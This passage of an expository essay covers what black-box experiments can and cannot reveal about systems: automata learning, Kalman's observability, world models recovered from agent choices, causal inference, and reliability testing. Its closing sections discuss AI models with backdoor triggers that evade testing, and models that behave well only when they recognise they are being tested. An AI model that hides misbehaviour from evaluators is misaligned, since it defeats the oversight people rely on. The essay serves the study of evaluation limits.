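These savings depend heavily on the teacher. Suppose the machine is a lock that opens on one six-digit code and gives no feedback until it opens, and the investigator resets it before each attempt. The lock needs only eight states. Seven record the number of correct digits entered so far, from zero to six, and the eighth records that at least one digit was wrong.

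An investigator who can only run trials may need to try all million codes, and should expect to try about half a million, because each failed attempt rules out only one code. L* does no better with trials alone. Its first model is a lock that never opens, which fits every trial until someone enters the code. A teacher would correct that model by supplying the code, and the investigator could then work out the rest of the machine in roughly a thousand trials.

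Real systems rarely come with such a teacher, so investigators usually replace the equivalence query with many further tests and accept the model if it passes them all. If the tests are chosen at random, they are likely to miss any sufficiently rare behaviour. For the lock, each random code has a one-in-a-million chance of exposing the mistake.

The lock is much easier to learn if it clicks after every correct digit. The investigator can then find the digits one at a time, with at most ten attempts for each, or 60 in all. The lock still has eight states, so how hard a machine is to learn depends on whether its outputs show progress toward the states of interest, as well as on how many states it has.

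Other kinds of question would also help. In *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988), Angluin studied several that concern whole sets of inputs, such as whether a given set shares any members with the set to be learned. For the lock, one such question could be whether any code below 500,000 opens it. Each answer halves the number of possible codes, so 20 questions are enough. Nobody can ask such a question by typing in codes, but someone who has taken the cover off may be able to answer it by looking at the mechanism.

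### Learning real machines

Engineers now use these methods on working systems. Ayoughi, Jodat and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of Cyber-Physical Systems*, list earlier successes with communication protocols such as Bluetooth Low Energy and TCP, a lift controller, a biometric passport and autonomous driving systems. They also explain that engineers often can't use active methods such as L*, which require an interface that accepts queries and a reliable way to steer the system into different states. Each run of a physical system can also be slow and expensive.

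The usual alternative is to learn from recorded runs. Ayoughi and colleagues first arrange the records in a tree, with one path for each run. This initial model contains only the observed behaviour. A program then merges states that have the same output, provided that the merger doesn't contradict the records. Merging lets the model make predictions about new series of inputs, but any merger could be a mistake.

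These methods also need a short list of input symbols, but many inputs are numbers. One system in the study monitors a network for attacks and reports one of five conditions, from "Safe" to "Alert". Its inputs include the number of traffic flows through a router. In a simplified version of the learned model, the method divided this number into low (below 454), medium (454 to 3,499) and high (3,500 and over), choosing the boundaries that best predicted the reported condition. In tests on this system and an aircraft autopilot, the resulting models had on average 49% fewer states and transitions than models built with ranges chosen by experts, and were 42% more accurate.

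The written requirements mentioned only three of the monitor's five conditions. From the learned model, the engineers could see how the monitor behaved in the other two without opening the software. But the procedure stops gathering data once the runs have covered all the known conditions, or several runs in a row have revealed no new one. That is reasonable when ordinary traffic is likely to reach every condition. With the silent lock, data gathering would almost certainly stop before anybody saw it open.

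### Parts that inputs can't reach or outputs don't show

A lock is hard to learn because the response to one code gives no information about the responses to others. A linear system is easier to learn because the response to two inputs added together is the sum of their separate responses, and doubling an input doubles the response. An engineer can therefore send one sharp pulse into each input channel of a system at rest, record the outputs, and use that record to calculate the response to any other input signal.

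Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, asked how much of the system itself such a record determines. He worked mainly with systems that change continuously, but the idea is easier to see in steps. Let x be a list of the numbers that make up the state, u the input and y the output:

x(t + 1) = F x(t) + G u(t), and y(t) = H x(t).

The matrix F says how the state numbers affect each other from one step to the next, G how the input affects them, and H how they affect the output. Here is an example with three state numbers:

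```
    | 0.5  0    0   |        | 1 |
F = | 0    1.1  0   |    G = | 1 |    H = | 1  0  1 |
    | 0    0    0.9 |        | 0 |
```

The first number, x₁, halves at each step, responds to the input and appears in the output. The second, x₂, grows by a tenth at each step and responds to the input, but doesn't appear in the output. The third, x₃, shrinks by a tenth at each step and appears in the output, but doesn't respond to the input.

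If all three start at zero and the engineer sends in a single pulse of 1, the outputs that follow are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. These are HG, HFG and HF²G, and the output k steps after the pulse is 0.5 to the power k − 1. A system that contained only x₁ would give the same outputs. But 100 steps after the pulse, x₂ has passed 12,000. If x₂ were the pressure in a pipe, the pipe might burst without the outputs ever showing that the pressure was rising.

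Kalman showed that every linear system divides into four parts, according to whether inputs can drive them, which he called controllability, and whether outputs show them, which he called observability. Responses to pulses identify only the part that is both controllable and observable. Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, blamed numerous inaccurate stability analyses on engineers who neglected this limit and treated a description of inputs and outputs as if it described the whole system.

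Tests determine even the identifiable part of a system only up to a change of coordinates. In the example, someone could replace x₁ with z = 2x₁, double the input's effect on it and halve its effect on the output, and no test would show the difference. The investigator who guessed the wrong fractions in Powers's system made this kind of mistake, since their hidden number was twice the real B.

Kalman also gave the example of an electrical network containing a coil, a capacitor and resistors, with values chosen so that the effects of the coil and the capacitor cancel at the terminals. If the network starts at rest, the current is always proportional to the voltage, as it would be in a single resistor. An engineer could use the network as a resistor, but if they removed the capacitor, assuming it did nothing, the current would no longer always be proportional to the voltage.

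Kalman saw that Moore's theorem about the smallest machine and his own result were "concerned with the same abstract facts". A machine that can get from any state to any other corresponds to a fully controllable system, and two states that an investigator cannot tell apart by any experiment correspond to a difference that never appears in the outputs. In both cases an investigator can recover the smallest system that accounts for the behaviour. This smallest system is enough to predict outputs as long as the real system starts at rest and nobody alters it, but not to repair the real system or decide whether it is safe. Kalman added that nothing was known at the time about similar problems in nonlinear systems, which include most systems of interest today.

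### What an agent's choices reveal about its surroundings

An agent is a system that chooses actions to reach goals. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that the choices of a sufficiently capable agent contain enough information to reconstruct its environment. They define a world model as an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

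The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent sees the environment's full state and doesn't choose its actions at random. A goal can be a series of up to n smaller goals, or a choice between several such series, where n is the depth of the goals. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is the agent's failure rate.

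Suppose a robot is in a building with a heavy door that opens with probability 0.3 when the robot pushes it. A tester who doesn't know this number asks the robot to push the door ten times, returning to the same place before each push. The robot must choose between two alternatives, that the door will open at most r times or that it will open more than r times, and it succeeds if the one it chose comes true. It has to choose at the start, because the two alternatives require different first moves.

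When r is 2, a perfect robot bets on more than two openings, because that outcome has a probability of 0.62. When r is 3, it bets on at most three, because that outcome has a probability of 0.65. The robot's bet switches between 2 and 3, so the tester estimates the door's probability of opening as 3 out of 10. No door has to open, since the tester needs to know only what the robot would do first. Repeating this procedure for every combination of state, action and next state gives a complete world model.

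Robots that are less than perfect may switch slightly too early or too late, which makes the estimate less exact. The error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For the door, a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1 give an error of at most 0.07. If the agent succeeds only a tenth as often as it could, the maximum error rises to about 0.2, but increasing the depth to 10,001 lowers it to 0.02. An agent that can carry out very long plans must therefore have learned accurate information about its environment, even if it often fails.

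The limit is much less useful for rare events. If an action leads to some state once in a thousand times, a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1 allow an error of almost 0.005, nearly five times the probability, so an agent within the limit may treat the event as impossible. Richens and colleagues also prove that agents concerned only with the next step need not reveal any of the probabilities. Such an agent picks whichever action is more likely to work, and makes the same choice whether the chances are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1.

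The researchers tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the conditions of the theorem. The recovered probabilities were still close to the true ones on average, and got closer as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

It isn't obvious when anyone would need this method. A tester who could watch the robot long enough to confirm that it was competent could also count how often the door opened. Richens and colleagues are thinking of environments that people can't model well, where overseers might extract a world model from a capable agent and use it to check the agent's plans. But the overseers would then have to take the agent's competence partly on trust.

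### Random choices and hidden states

Two of the assumptions, that the agent never chooses at random and that it sees everything, rule out many real agents. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both. If the agent may choose at random, its failure rate has to be below one half. The reason is that an agent that tosses a coin between two alternatives always has at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices reveal nothing. For n pushes of the door, which require goals of depth 2n + 1, the error is at most

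√( 2P(1 − P)L / n ) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L is the natural logarithm of 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ).

With 100 pushes and a failure rate of 0.1, this comes to about 0.07.

Cifuentes also uses much simpler goals. The robot's goal with ten pushes, written out in full, covers all 1,024 possible series of outcomes. He replaces it with a choice between two series, one in which the door opens r times in a row and one in which it stays shut s times in a row. A perfect robot would rather bet on three failures in a row (0.34) than on one opening (0.3), but would choose one opening over four failures in a row (0.24). Those two choices put the door's probability of opening between 0.276 and 0.318. For agents that don't choose at random, the method's error shrinks roughly as (log n)/n, faster than in the original theorem.

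The result for agents that can't see everything holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof refer to the true states, so an agent can reach a goal without knowing that it has. Its best plan is to make the right first move and then act at random until it has visited the necessary states, because delay isn't penalised. The only skill it needs is to judge which alternative is more likely, and that judgement reveals the probability. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, it could do perfectly well without knowing the underlying states. Cifuentes adds that the theorem might also fail if slow success counted for less. The extension therefore gives little assurance about an agent that works from partial information under time pressure.

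### A model of the environment is not a model of the agent

Neither theorem describes how the agent works. The procedure returns the probability that the door opens, and it would return the same number whether the robot calculates its plans from equations or looks up its moves in an enormous table, as Block's conversation machine does. Richens and colleagues say their proof shows that the agent's choices contain the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

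The probabilities also describe the real environment, within the stated error, and the agent's own beliefs about it may differ. The same procedure can recover those beliefs if the tester assumes that the agent does well by the standards of its own beliefs instead of assuming that it does well in the world. The original method could fail on an agent that has a good model of its environment but plans badly, whereas researchers with internal access might still find that model in its activations.

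Some facts about the environment also stay hidden. Richens and colleagues consider two quantities that change at the same step, where one influences the other. Almost any set of transition probabilities is consistent with influence in either direction, so even a perfect agent need not know which quantity is the cause. A tester therefore can't learn from the agent's choices what would happen if somebody fixed one of the quantities from outside.

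The theorems support the conclusion that a competent AI agent has learned a good deal about the world it acts in, and they require only black-box access to the agent. But they don't help predict what it will do with a goal outside the range in which it is known to be competent, or after a change to its weights.

### Recovering a neural network's weights

Queries can sometimes recover the numbers inside a network as well. Many networks are built from units that add up their inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and output either the result or zero, whichever is larger. Consider a tiny network with one input x, two such units and the output

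3 · max(0, 2x − 4) + max(0, x − 5).

The output is zero until x reaches 2, rises with a slope of 6 until x reaches 5, and rises with a slope of 7 after that. An investigator who knows that the network has two units of this kind can find the two bends, measure the slopes on either side of each, and write down a network that gives the same output for every x.

The recovered weights may differ from the original ones. The first term could equally be 6 · max(0, x − 2), and the two units could be in either order. Mathematicians call such changes symmetries because they leave the network's behaviour unchanged. They correspond to the change of coordinates in Kalman's theorem. A unit that has no effect on the network's output would be impossible to find, like the number x₂ that never appeared in the output.

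The bends also have to lie within the range of inputs the investigator tests. If the network had a third unit that became active only when x passed a million, an investigator who stopped at a thousand would recover a network that matched the original on every input tested but was wrong once x passed a million. If they knew how many units to expect, they would at least know that one was missing.

Researchers have recovered small multi-layer networks in full, one layer at a time, starting from the input. This takes many queries and very precise numerical outputs, and it gets harder as the network gets deeper. These networks are far smaller than the ones behind chatbots, whose public interfaces usually return words and few or no exact numbers. For some commercial language models, researchers have recovered the final layer through the interface, again only up to a symmetry. Anyone who recovered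 all the weights of a large model would still have to work out what they do, just as its developer does.

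## What interventions on inputs leave undetermined

Setting a system's inputs can reveal things that watching it can't, because the people or processes that normally set the inputs may favour some cases over others. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an imaginary drug. In the records, 74% of the patients who took it survived, compared with 32% of those who didn't. Yet if officials gave the drug to everybody, only 25% would survive, and if they gave it to nobody, 40% would.

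A quarter of these patients have a natural resistance to the disease. The drug helps them, but everyone else who takes it dies. Almost all the resistant patients have high blood pressure, and none of the other patients do. Doctors usually give the drug to patients with high blood pressure and withhold it from the rest, so most of the people who took it were resistant.

A randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the drug, would show that 25% of patients survive with it and 40% without it. Such a trial is an intervention, which means it sets a variable from outside instead of observing the value it takes. A statistician could also get both figures from the records by comparing patients with the same blood pressure. Among those with high blood pressure, 100% survive with the drug and 70% without it. Among the others, 2% survive with it and 31% without it. Averaging these rates, weighted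 by the groups' shares of patients (24% and 76%), gives the trial's results. But the statistician has to know that the doctors used no other sign of resistance, and can't confirm that from the survival records.

### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions like these into three levels. The first, association, concerns what seeing one thing implies about another. Pearl's example in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) is that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. Statisticians write P(y | x) for the probability of y among cases where X happened to be x. The second, intervention, concerns what happens if somebody sets X to x, which Pearl writes as P(y | do(x)).

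A counterfactual question is about how a past case would have gone if something had been different. For example, of the patients who went without a drug and died, what share would have survived with it? Bareinboim and colleagues put the answer at about 2%. No trial can measure this directly, since nobody can bring those patients back and treat them. Pearl's note *3 layer causal hierarchy* explains that randomised trials can estimate the effects of interventions, whereas counterfactuals require equations for how each variable gets its value, or at least some properties of those equations.

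Such a set of equations is called a structural causal model. Each equation calculates one variable from other variables and hidden factors, and the model gives probabilities for the hidden factors. To predict the effect of an intervention on a variable, one replaces its equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. To answer a counterfactual question, one first narrows the hidden factors to those that fit what happened, then makes the same replacement.

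### A coin inside the box

Suppose a box has a switch, X, that can be set to 0 or 1, and a lamp, Y, that is dark (0) or lit (1). On each trial, a device inside the box tosses a fair coin, U, which comes up 0 or 1. In system 1, Y = U, so the switch does nothing. In system 2, Y = X xor U, so the lamp lights when exactly one of X and U is 1.

| Coin | System 1, switch at 0 | System 1, switch at 1 | System 2, switch at 0 | System 2, switch at 1 |
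|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | dark | dark | dark | lit |
| 1 | lit | lit | lit | dark |

In both systems the lamp lights half the time, however the investigator sets the switch. The two are behaviourally equivalent, so the investigator could not tell them apart even after a million trials.

Suppose the switch was at 0 and the lamp lit, so the coin must have been 1. If the switch had been at 1, the lamp would still have lit in system 1 but stayed dark in system 2. Bareinboim and colleagues use the same construction for a patient who took a treatment and died. Without the treatment, the patient would still have died in one of their models but lived in the other. A trial gives the distribution of outcomes for each setting separately, but the counterfactual depends on how the outcomes under the two settings are related in a single case. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*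 (2026) recasts Pearl's levels in these terms.

Although nobody will ever repeat that toss, this difference matters to someone who has to decide whether a treatment killed a patient. It also matters if somebody alters the box. If the coin device jams at 1, the lamp in system 1 will always be lit, while the lamp in system 2 will be lit only when the switch is at 0. Nobody can predict from the earlier trials which will happen.

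Trials sometimes leave much less uncertainty. Suppose 90% of patients recover with a treatment and 20% without it. Then at least 70% of patients recover only if treated, and at most 80% do, because the other 20% recover without treatment.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues' causal hierarchy theorem shows that the coin example is typical. For almost any structural causal model, there is another that implies all the same associations but a different result for some intervention. There is also one that implies all the same associations and intervention results but a different answer to some counterfactual question.

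"Almost any" here means that a model drawn at random from any smooth probability distribution has zero chance of being an exception. Exceptions can still exist, just as a dart has zero chance of hitting one exact point on a board even though the point is there. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, note that the step from association to intervention has no exceptions, but the step from intervention to counterfactual has some. Any fully deterministic system is one of these. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) argues that language models are another special case, in which all three levels take the same form for questions that condition only on the model's root variable.

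Engineers don't choose their designs at random, however, so exceptions can be common in practice even if their probability under the theorem is zero. A gearbox with rigid gears, for example, is deterministic, so its owner can find out what the wheel would have done after half a turn of the crank by giving the crank half a turn. The theorem also guarantees only that some question stays open, and it may be a question nobody needs to answer.

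The owner still can't prove by experiment that the gearbox is an exception. Ibeling and Icard show that even unlimited ideal experiments can't statistically verify any assumption strong enough to justify every counterfactual inference. The owner's confidence that chance plays no part has to come partly from knowing about gears.

### Altering a part between the input and the output

The hidden part in the coin example was a source of chance, but the same problem arises when the hidden part carries the input's effect to the output. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Blood pressure also affects the outcome. The AI has learned exactly what each treatment does to its patients. Doctors then want to use it for people who take a second drug, which gives everyone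 healthy blood pressure. Which treatment will the AI choose?

Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that the AI could have. Both correctly predict the results of every treatment tested, including the resulting blood pressures, but they predict different success rates when the second drug sets the blood pressure.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Both models, as tested | 40% | 60% |
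| First model, blood pressure fixed | 20% | 80% |
| Second model, blood pressure fixed | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model would choose B, and an AI with the second would choose A. An observer can't tell from an AI's past choices which treatment it will choose, even after seeing the results of both.

The reason is that only 40% of the patients already had healthy blood pressure. The second drug changes nothing for them, so their results are known. Half of them do well on A, and all of them do well on B. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond with healthy blood pressure, and anywhere from none to all of them might do well. A's success rate could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 80%, and B's anywhere from 40% to 100%. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

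If 90% of patients already had healthy blood pressure, each range would be only ten points wide, and the observer could often predict the choice. Bellot and colleagues prove a general version of this test. It assumes that the AI picks whatever its internal model rates as best, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the original setting. They also prove that an observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether the AI regards its own decisions as fair or harmful.

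An experiment that varies only the input leaves the intermediate part working by its usual rule. The data therefore lack combinations that the rule never produces, such as healthy blood pressure in a patient whose blood pressure would normally be unhealthy. Replacing the part may create those combinations.

### What would settle the question

The most direct solution is to change the part and see what happens. A trial of both treatments in people who take the second drug would show which works better for them. Giving the AI such cases would show which treatment it picks. For the box, somebody could jam the coin device and try the switch in both positions.

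Looking inside the box is sometimes enough to identify the system. If the investigator knows that it is one of the two systems, they can tell which by setting the switch to 1 and looking at the coin in a single trial, because the lamp matches the coin in system 1 and differs from it in system 2. An investigator who can repeat the same toss with a different switch setting doesn't need to see the coin. A programmer can do this with software that draws its random numbers from a seed, by running it again with the same seed and a different input.

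Assumptions can take the place of measurements. Suppose the investigator knows that moving the switch from 0 to 1 never puts out a lamp that would otherwise have been lit. That rules out system 2. Because the lamp lights equally often in both positions, it also implies that the switch never affects the lamp. For larger systems, investigators often assume a diagram of which variables directly affect which others. *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) gives methods for determining which causal questions an investigator can answer by combining such a diagram with the data.

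Mistaken assumptions can lead an observer to a confident wrong answer. In the medical example, an observer might assume that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and the outcome. The patients with healthy blood pressure would then be a fair sample of everyone, and the observer would predict success rates of 50% for A and 100% for B. Neither of the two internal models gives those figures, and in the second model, A is better than B.

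Investigators also commonly assume that effects don't cancel exactly. *Gears vs Behavior* relies on this assumption to infer that if a wheel's rotation depends only on what the crank is doing now, the gearbox probably contains no flywheel, or only one that is small or disconnected. The inference is sensible for an ordinary gearbox, but Kalman's electrical network would pass the same test when started from rest, even though it contains two parts with memory, a coil and a capacitor, whose effects cancel at the terminals.

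### What an adaptable agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that adapts well to a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, meaning a model of which variables directly affect which others, and with what probabilities. The shifts are interventions on the environment's variables, such as fixing or shifting their values, and random mixtures of these interventions. The agent is told what has changed and must then choose well without further training.

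A tester can recover the probabilities from the points at which the agent changes its decision, as with the robot that bet on the door. Suppose an agent bets on whether an alarm is ringing in a distant building, and smoke sets off the alarm with probability 0.7. A tester tells the agent that, with probability q, somebody has filled the building with smoke, and that otherwise somebody has disconnected the alarm. The alarm then rings with probability 0.7q. A perfect agent bets that it is ringing only if that probability is more than one half, so its bet changes when q is 5/7. The tester can then calculate the probability that smoke sets off the alarm as 0.5 ÷ (5/7) = 0.7. Similar questions about a building with clean air would show how much difference the smoke makes.

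For almost all environments that meet the theorem's conditions, one can recover the whole causal model of everything that affects an agent's success, including variables it never sees, from the choices of an agent that always chooses perfectly. If the agent falls slightly short of the best possible result, the recovered probabilities have errors roughly proportional to the shortfall, and the recovered model may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that anyone with a good causal model of the environment can work out good decisions after such changes.

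Suppose an agent has learned from records of who had a fever and who had an infection. If the infection causes the fever, a drug that removes everyone's fever will leave the number of infections unchanged. If fever made people vulnerable to infection, the drug would reduce infections. The same records fit both accounts. The theorem therefore implies that no training method, whatever kind of network it uses, can prepare the agent for the drug from those records alone unless it adds an assumption that happens to be right.

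So if an AI system adapts to every such change, it has learned much more than the correlations in its training data. But passing tests in a dozen new environments doesn't meet the theorem's condition, which covers changes to every variable in the environment, including hidden ones. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that handles fewer changes to have learned a less complete causal model.

Even the complete model would not distinguish the two systems in the coin example, because in both the lamp has a probability of one half whatever the position of the switch. An agent could therefore adapt perfectly whenever somebody set the switch or the lamp from outside and still not know what would happen if the coin jammed. To learn that, it would have to treat the coin as one of the variables that can change.

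The theorem also doesn't apply if one decision is best in every environment, because the agent can then succeed without knowing anything about its surroundings. It covers changes in the environment but not changes in the agent's goal, which are the subject of the later theorem by Richens and colleagues on general agents. The original proof also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, as when a program labels an image. That excludes most robots, but *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions change their surroundings.

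The ban on further training is a more important restriction for anyone who wants to replace a model with interaction. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor has to make good decisions immediately, without trial and error, and so needs to know how the treatment affects the patients' diseases. If the doctor could safely experiment on the new ward, the theorem would not require them to know this in advance.

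## How many tests are needed to rule out rare behaviour

A doctor who experiments on a new ward, or a developer who tests a chatbot before release, must decide how many trials are enough. For rare behaviour, elementary probability gives the same answer whether the system is a gearbox, an autopilot or a language model.

Suppose a system misbehaves on a fraction e of test inputs, and a tester draws m inputs independently at random. Each test misses the misbehaviour with probability 1 − e, so all m tests miss it with probability (1 − e)^m. If e is one in a thousand, 1,000 tests have a 37% chance of missing it. The tester needs about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and about 4,600 for a 99% chance.

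The same formula turns a clean record into a limit on e. Setting (1 − e)^m equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives m × ln(1 − e) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small e, ln(1 − e) is very close to −e, so the limit is about 3/m, which statisticians call a 95% upper bound. After 10,000 clean tests the bound is 0.0003. This means that if e were any higher, fewer than one in twenty series of 10,000 tests would come out clean. It doesn't mean that e has a 95% probability of being below 0.0003.

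The 3/m rule requires no model of the system, however complex the system is. But the tester must be able to recognise a failure, and the bound applies to later use only if the inputs there resemble the test inputs. A bound ten times lower also takes ten times as many tests. If people hold a hundred million conversations a day with a chatbot, a behaviour that occurs in one conversation in a million will appear about a hundred times a day. The developer would need three million tests without a failure to lower the bound even to that rate.

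### Software that must almost never fail

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered an aircraft system that fails with a probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. On average, such a system runs for ten billion hours before it fails. Testers running one copy should therefore expect to wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they run 10,000 copies. By the 3/m rule, they would need to run the system for three times as long without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it was that reliable.

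A requirement of no more than one failure per billion hours is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that a system with that failure rate still has about a one-in-ten chance of failing somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft may carry many such systems.

Running tests faster than real time helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. Flight-control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so its tests can run little faster than real time.

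Engineers can also repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the falling failure rate. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to these results and calculated that the program would need 23 repairs to reach the aircraft standard. Finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that faults causing the most failures tend to appear first, so the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

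They also calculated that, for somebody with no prior opinion about the failure rate, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of lasting another t hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about one chance in a thousand of lasting another million. An engineer can start with a more favourable opinion if there are good grounds for it. But to conclude after a 1,000-hour test that the system has an even chance of lasting a million hours, the engineer must be nearly that confident before the test begins.

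### Confidence from knowledge of the parts

Knowing how a system is built might provide that confidence. Suppose three teams each write a program to the same requirements, and the system follows the majority. If each program fails once in a million runs and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together in about three runs in a trillion. Testers could establish the one-in-a-million figure for each program separately instead of testing the whole system a trillion times.

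However, the calculation assumes that failures are independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everybody, so when one program fails, another is more likely to fail too.

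Testers also cannot confirm that failures are independent at the low rates that matter. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. That is roughly a thousand times as often as independence implies, yet a hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure. The system model avoids an impossible test of the whole system only by assuming independence, which is just as hard to test.

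Popov (2013), in *Bayesian Reliability Assessment of Legacy Safety-Critical Systems*, says that confidence in a system may grow faster when assessors model its components. But they must first express their beliefs about how the components fail together. Four components that can each succeed or fail have 16 possible combinations, so even for this small system assessors must state their beliefs about 15 probabilities jointly (the 16th follows because they sum to 1).

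Mathematical proof has a similar weakness, since it applies to a description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Some complex software is very reliable, though. According to Littlewood and Strigini, American telephone switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. The evidence came from running many copies in service, where any failure affected real customers.

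### When tests differ from use

A self-driving car may be tested on very few snowy drives and then sold in a snowy region. The preprint *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) uses this example to introduce a mathematical study of AI testing. In the study, a model misbehaves when its input contains a trigger, which appears in a fraction e of test inputs and a larger fraction d of inputs after deployment. The loss gap, g, is the difference in average harm between inputs with and without the trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1.

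Srivastava compares this model with a safe one that gives the same outputs whenever the trigger is absent. A passive tester draws m random test inputs and then estimates the average harm the model will do in use. Whatever method the tester chooses, the expected error for at least one of the two models is at least

(d × g / 4) × (1 − e)^m.

Suppose the trigger appears in one in 100,000 test inputs but one in ten inputs during use, and the loss gap is 1. A tester who runs 10,000 tests has about a 9.5% chance of seeing the misbehaviour, and would need about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance. By the formula, the expected error is at least 0.023. If the safe model does no harm, the correct answer is either 0 or 0.1, so this minimum is nearly a quarter of the difference between them.

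The formula understates the difficulty in this case. A clean record is certain with the safe model and 90.5% likely with the other, so it hardly helps to tell them apart. The tester's best policy is to answer 0.0475 after a clean record, which gives an expected error of 0.0475 whichever model is real.

If the tester could draw inputs from actual use, where the rate of misbehaviour is 0.1, 29 of them would give a 95% chance of seeing it. The 3/m rule correctly bounds the rate among test inputs at 0.0003 after 10,000 tests, but that bound doesn't apply to the inputs in use.

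### Testers who choose inputs or look inside

An adaptive tester chooses each input based on earlier answers. Srivastava studies this case by scattering the triggers so thoroughly that earlier answers don't help the tester find the next one, just as a failed attempt on the six-digit lock doesn't help anyone find the code. Every new input then has the same chance, e, of containing the trigger, however the tester chooses it. The worst-case expected error is at least (e × g / 4) × (1 − me).

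With the same numbers, that is about 0.000002, roughly ten thousand times smaller than the passive bound. It is so small because scattering makes the triggers as rare in use, on average, as in tests, which leaves little harm to overlook. The theorem shows that choosing tests cleverly can't speed up the search for scattered triggers, but not that an adaptive tester would miss frequent harm.

Srivastava needs a cryptographic assumption for that. Whoever supplies the inputs in use must have a secret key for making triggers, and the tester must have neither the key nor any other way to make them. Every input in use can then contain a trigger, and no practical amount of testing will reveal one. This assumption fits a deliberately planted backdoor better than it fits a car in the snow.

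A tester with internal access could train an activation probe to recognise the trigger, then estimate how often the trigger occurs in use without judging any outputs. Suppose the probe is right for 90% of inputs with the trigger and 90% of those without it, and it flags 18% of the inputs in use. If p is the share of those inputs with the trigger, the flagged share is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p). Setting this equal to 0.18 gives p = (0.18 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.1, or 10%.

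Srivastava also gives a number of samples that should be enough to estimate the harm itself:

18 × ln(12/h) / (q² × r²).

Here r is the permitted error, h is the accepted chance of exceeding it, and q, which is 0.8 in the example, is the sum of the activation probe's two accuracy rates minus 1. To be 95% confident that the error is at most 0.05, the tester would need about 62,000 test inputs and the same number of inputs from use.

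This result is much less secure than the passive bound. The paper's method of correcting for the activation probe's mistakes contains an algebraic error. In the example, if inputs with the trigger have a harm of 1 and all others have a harm of 0, the estimate would settle at about 0.012 instead of the true 0.1, however many samples the tester collected. A better formula could probably fix this, but the method would still require inputs from actual use. A tester who had those inputs and could judge the outputs could reach the same precision by averaging the harm over only about 740 of them. The tester also has to know how accurate the activation probe is, and measuring that requires examples of the trigger that testing has failed to find.

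### Models that can recognise a test

Running more tests will eventually reveal any misbehaviour that has some chance of appearing in each test. If a model behaves well whenever somebody is testing it, that chance is zero, and a million tests are no more likely to reveal the misbehaviour than ten. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies this problem for alignment, treated as a hidden property that governs a model's behaviour in every situation, tested or not.

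His theorem is that a finite set of behavioural tests can't uniquely identify whether a model is aligned if the model's behaviour can depend on any signal that tends to differ between tests and ordinary use. A perfect record shows only that the model belongs to a group that would all have passed, and these models may behave differently elsewhere. A model can produce such a record without deceiving anyone, simply because it has come to rely on some quirk of the test questions.

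The theorem assumes that some possible models pass every test and misbehave elsewhere, which is already most of its conclusion. Tests can still expose failures and measure how well a model behaves under the tested conditions, and Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim otherwise. The theorem gives no estimate of how many real models pass the tests but misbehave elsewhere. That depends partly on their evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that they are being tested, which researchers have to measure.

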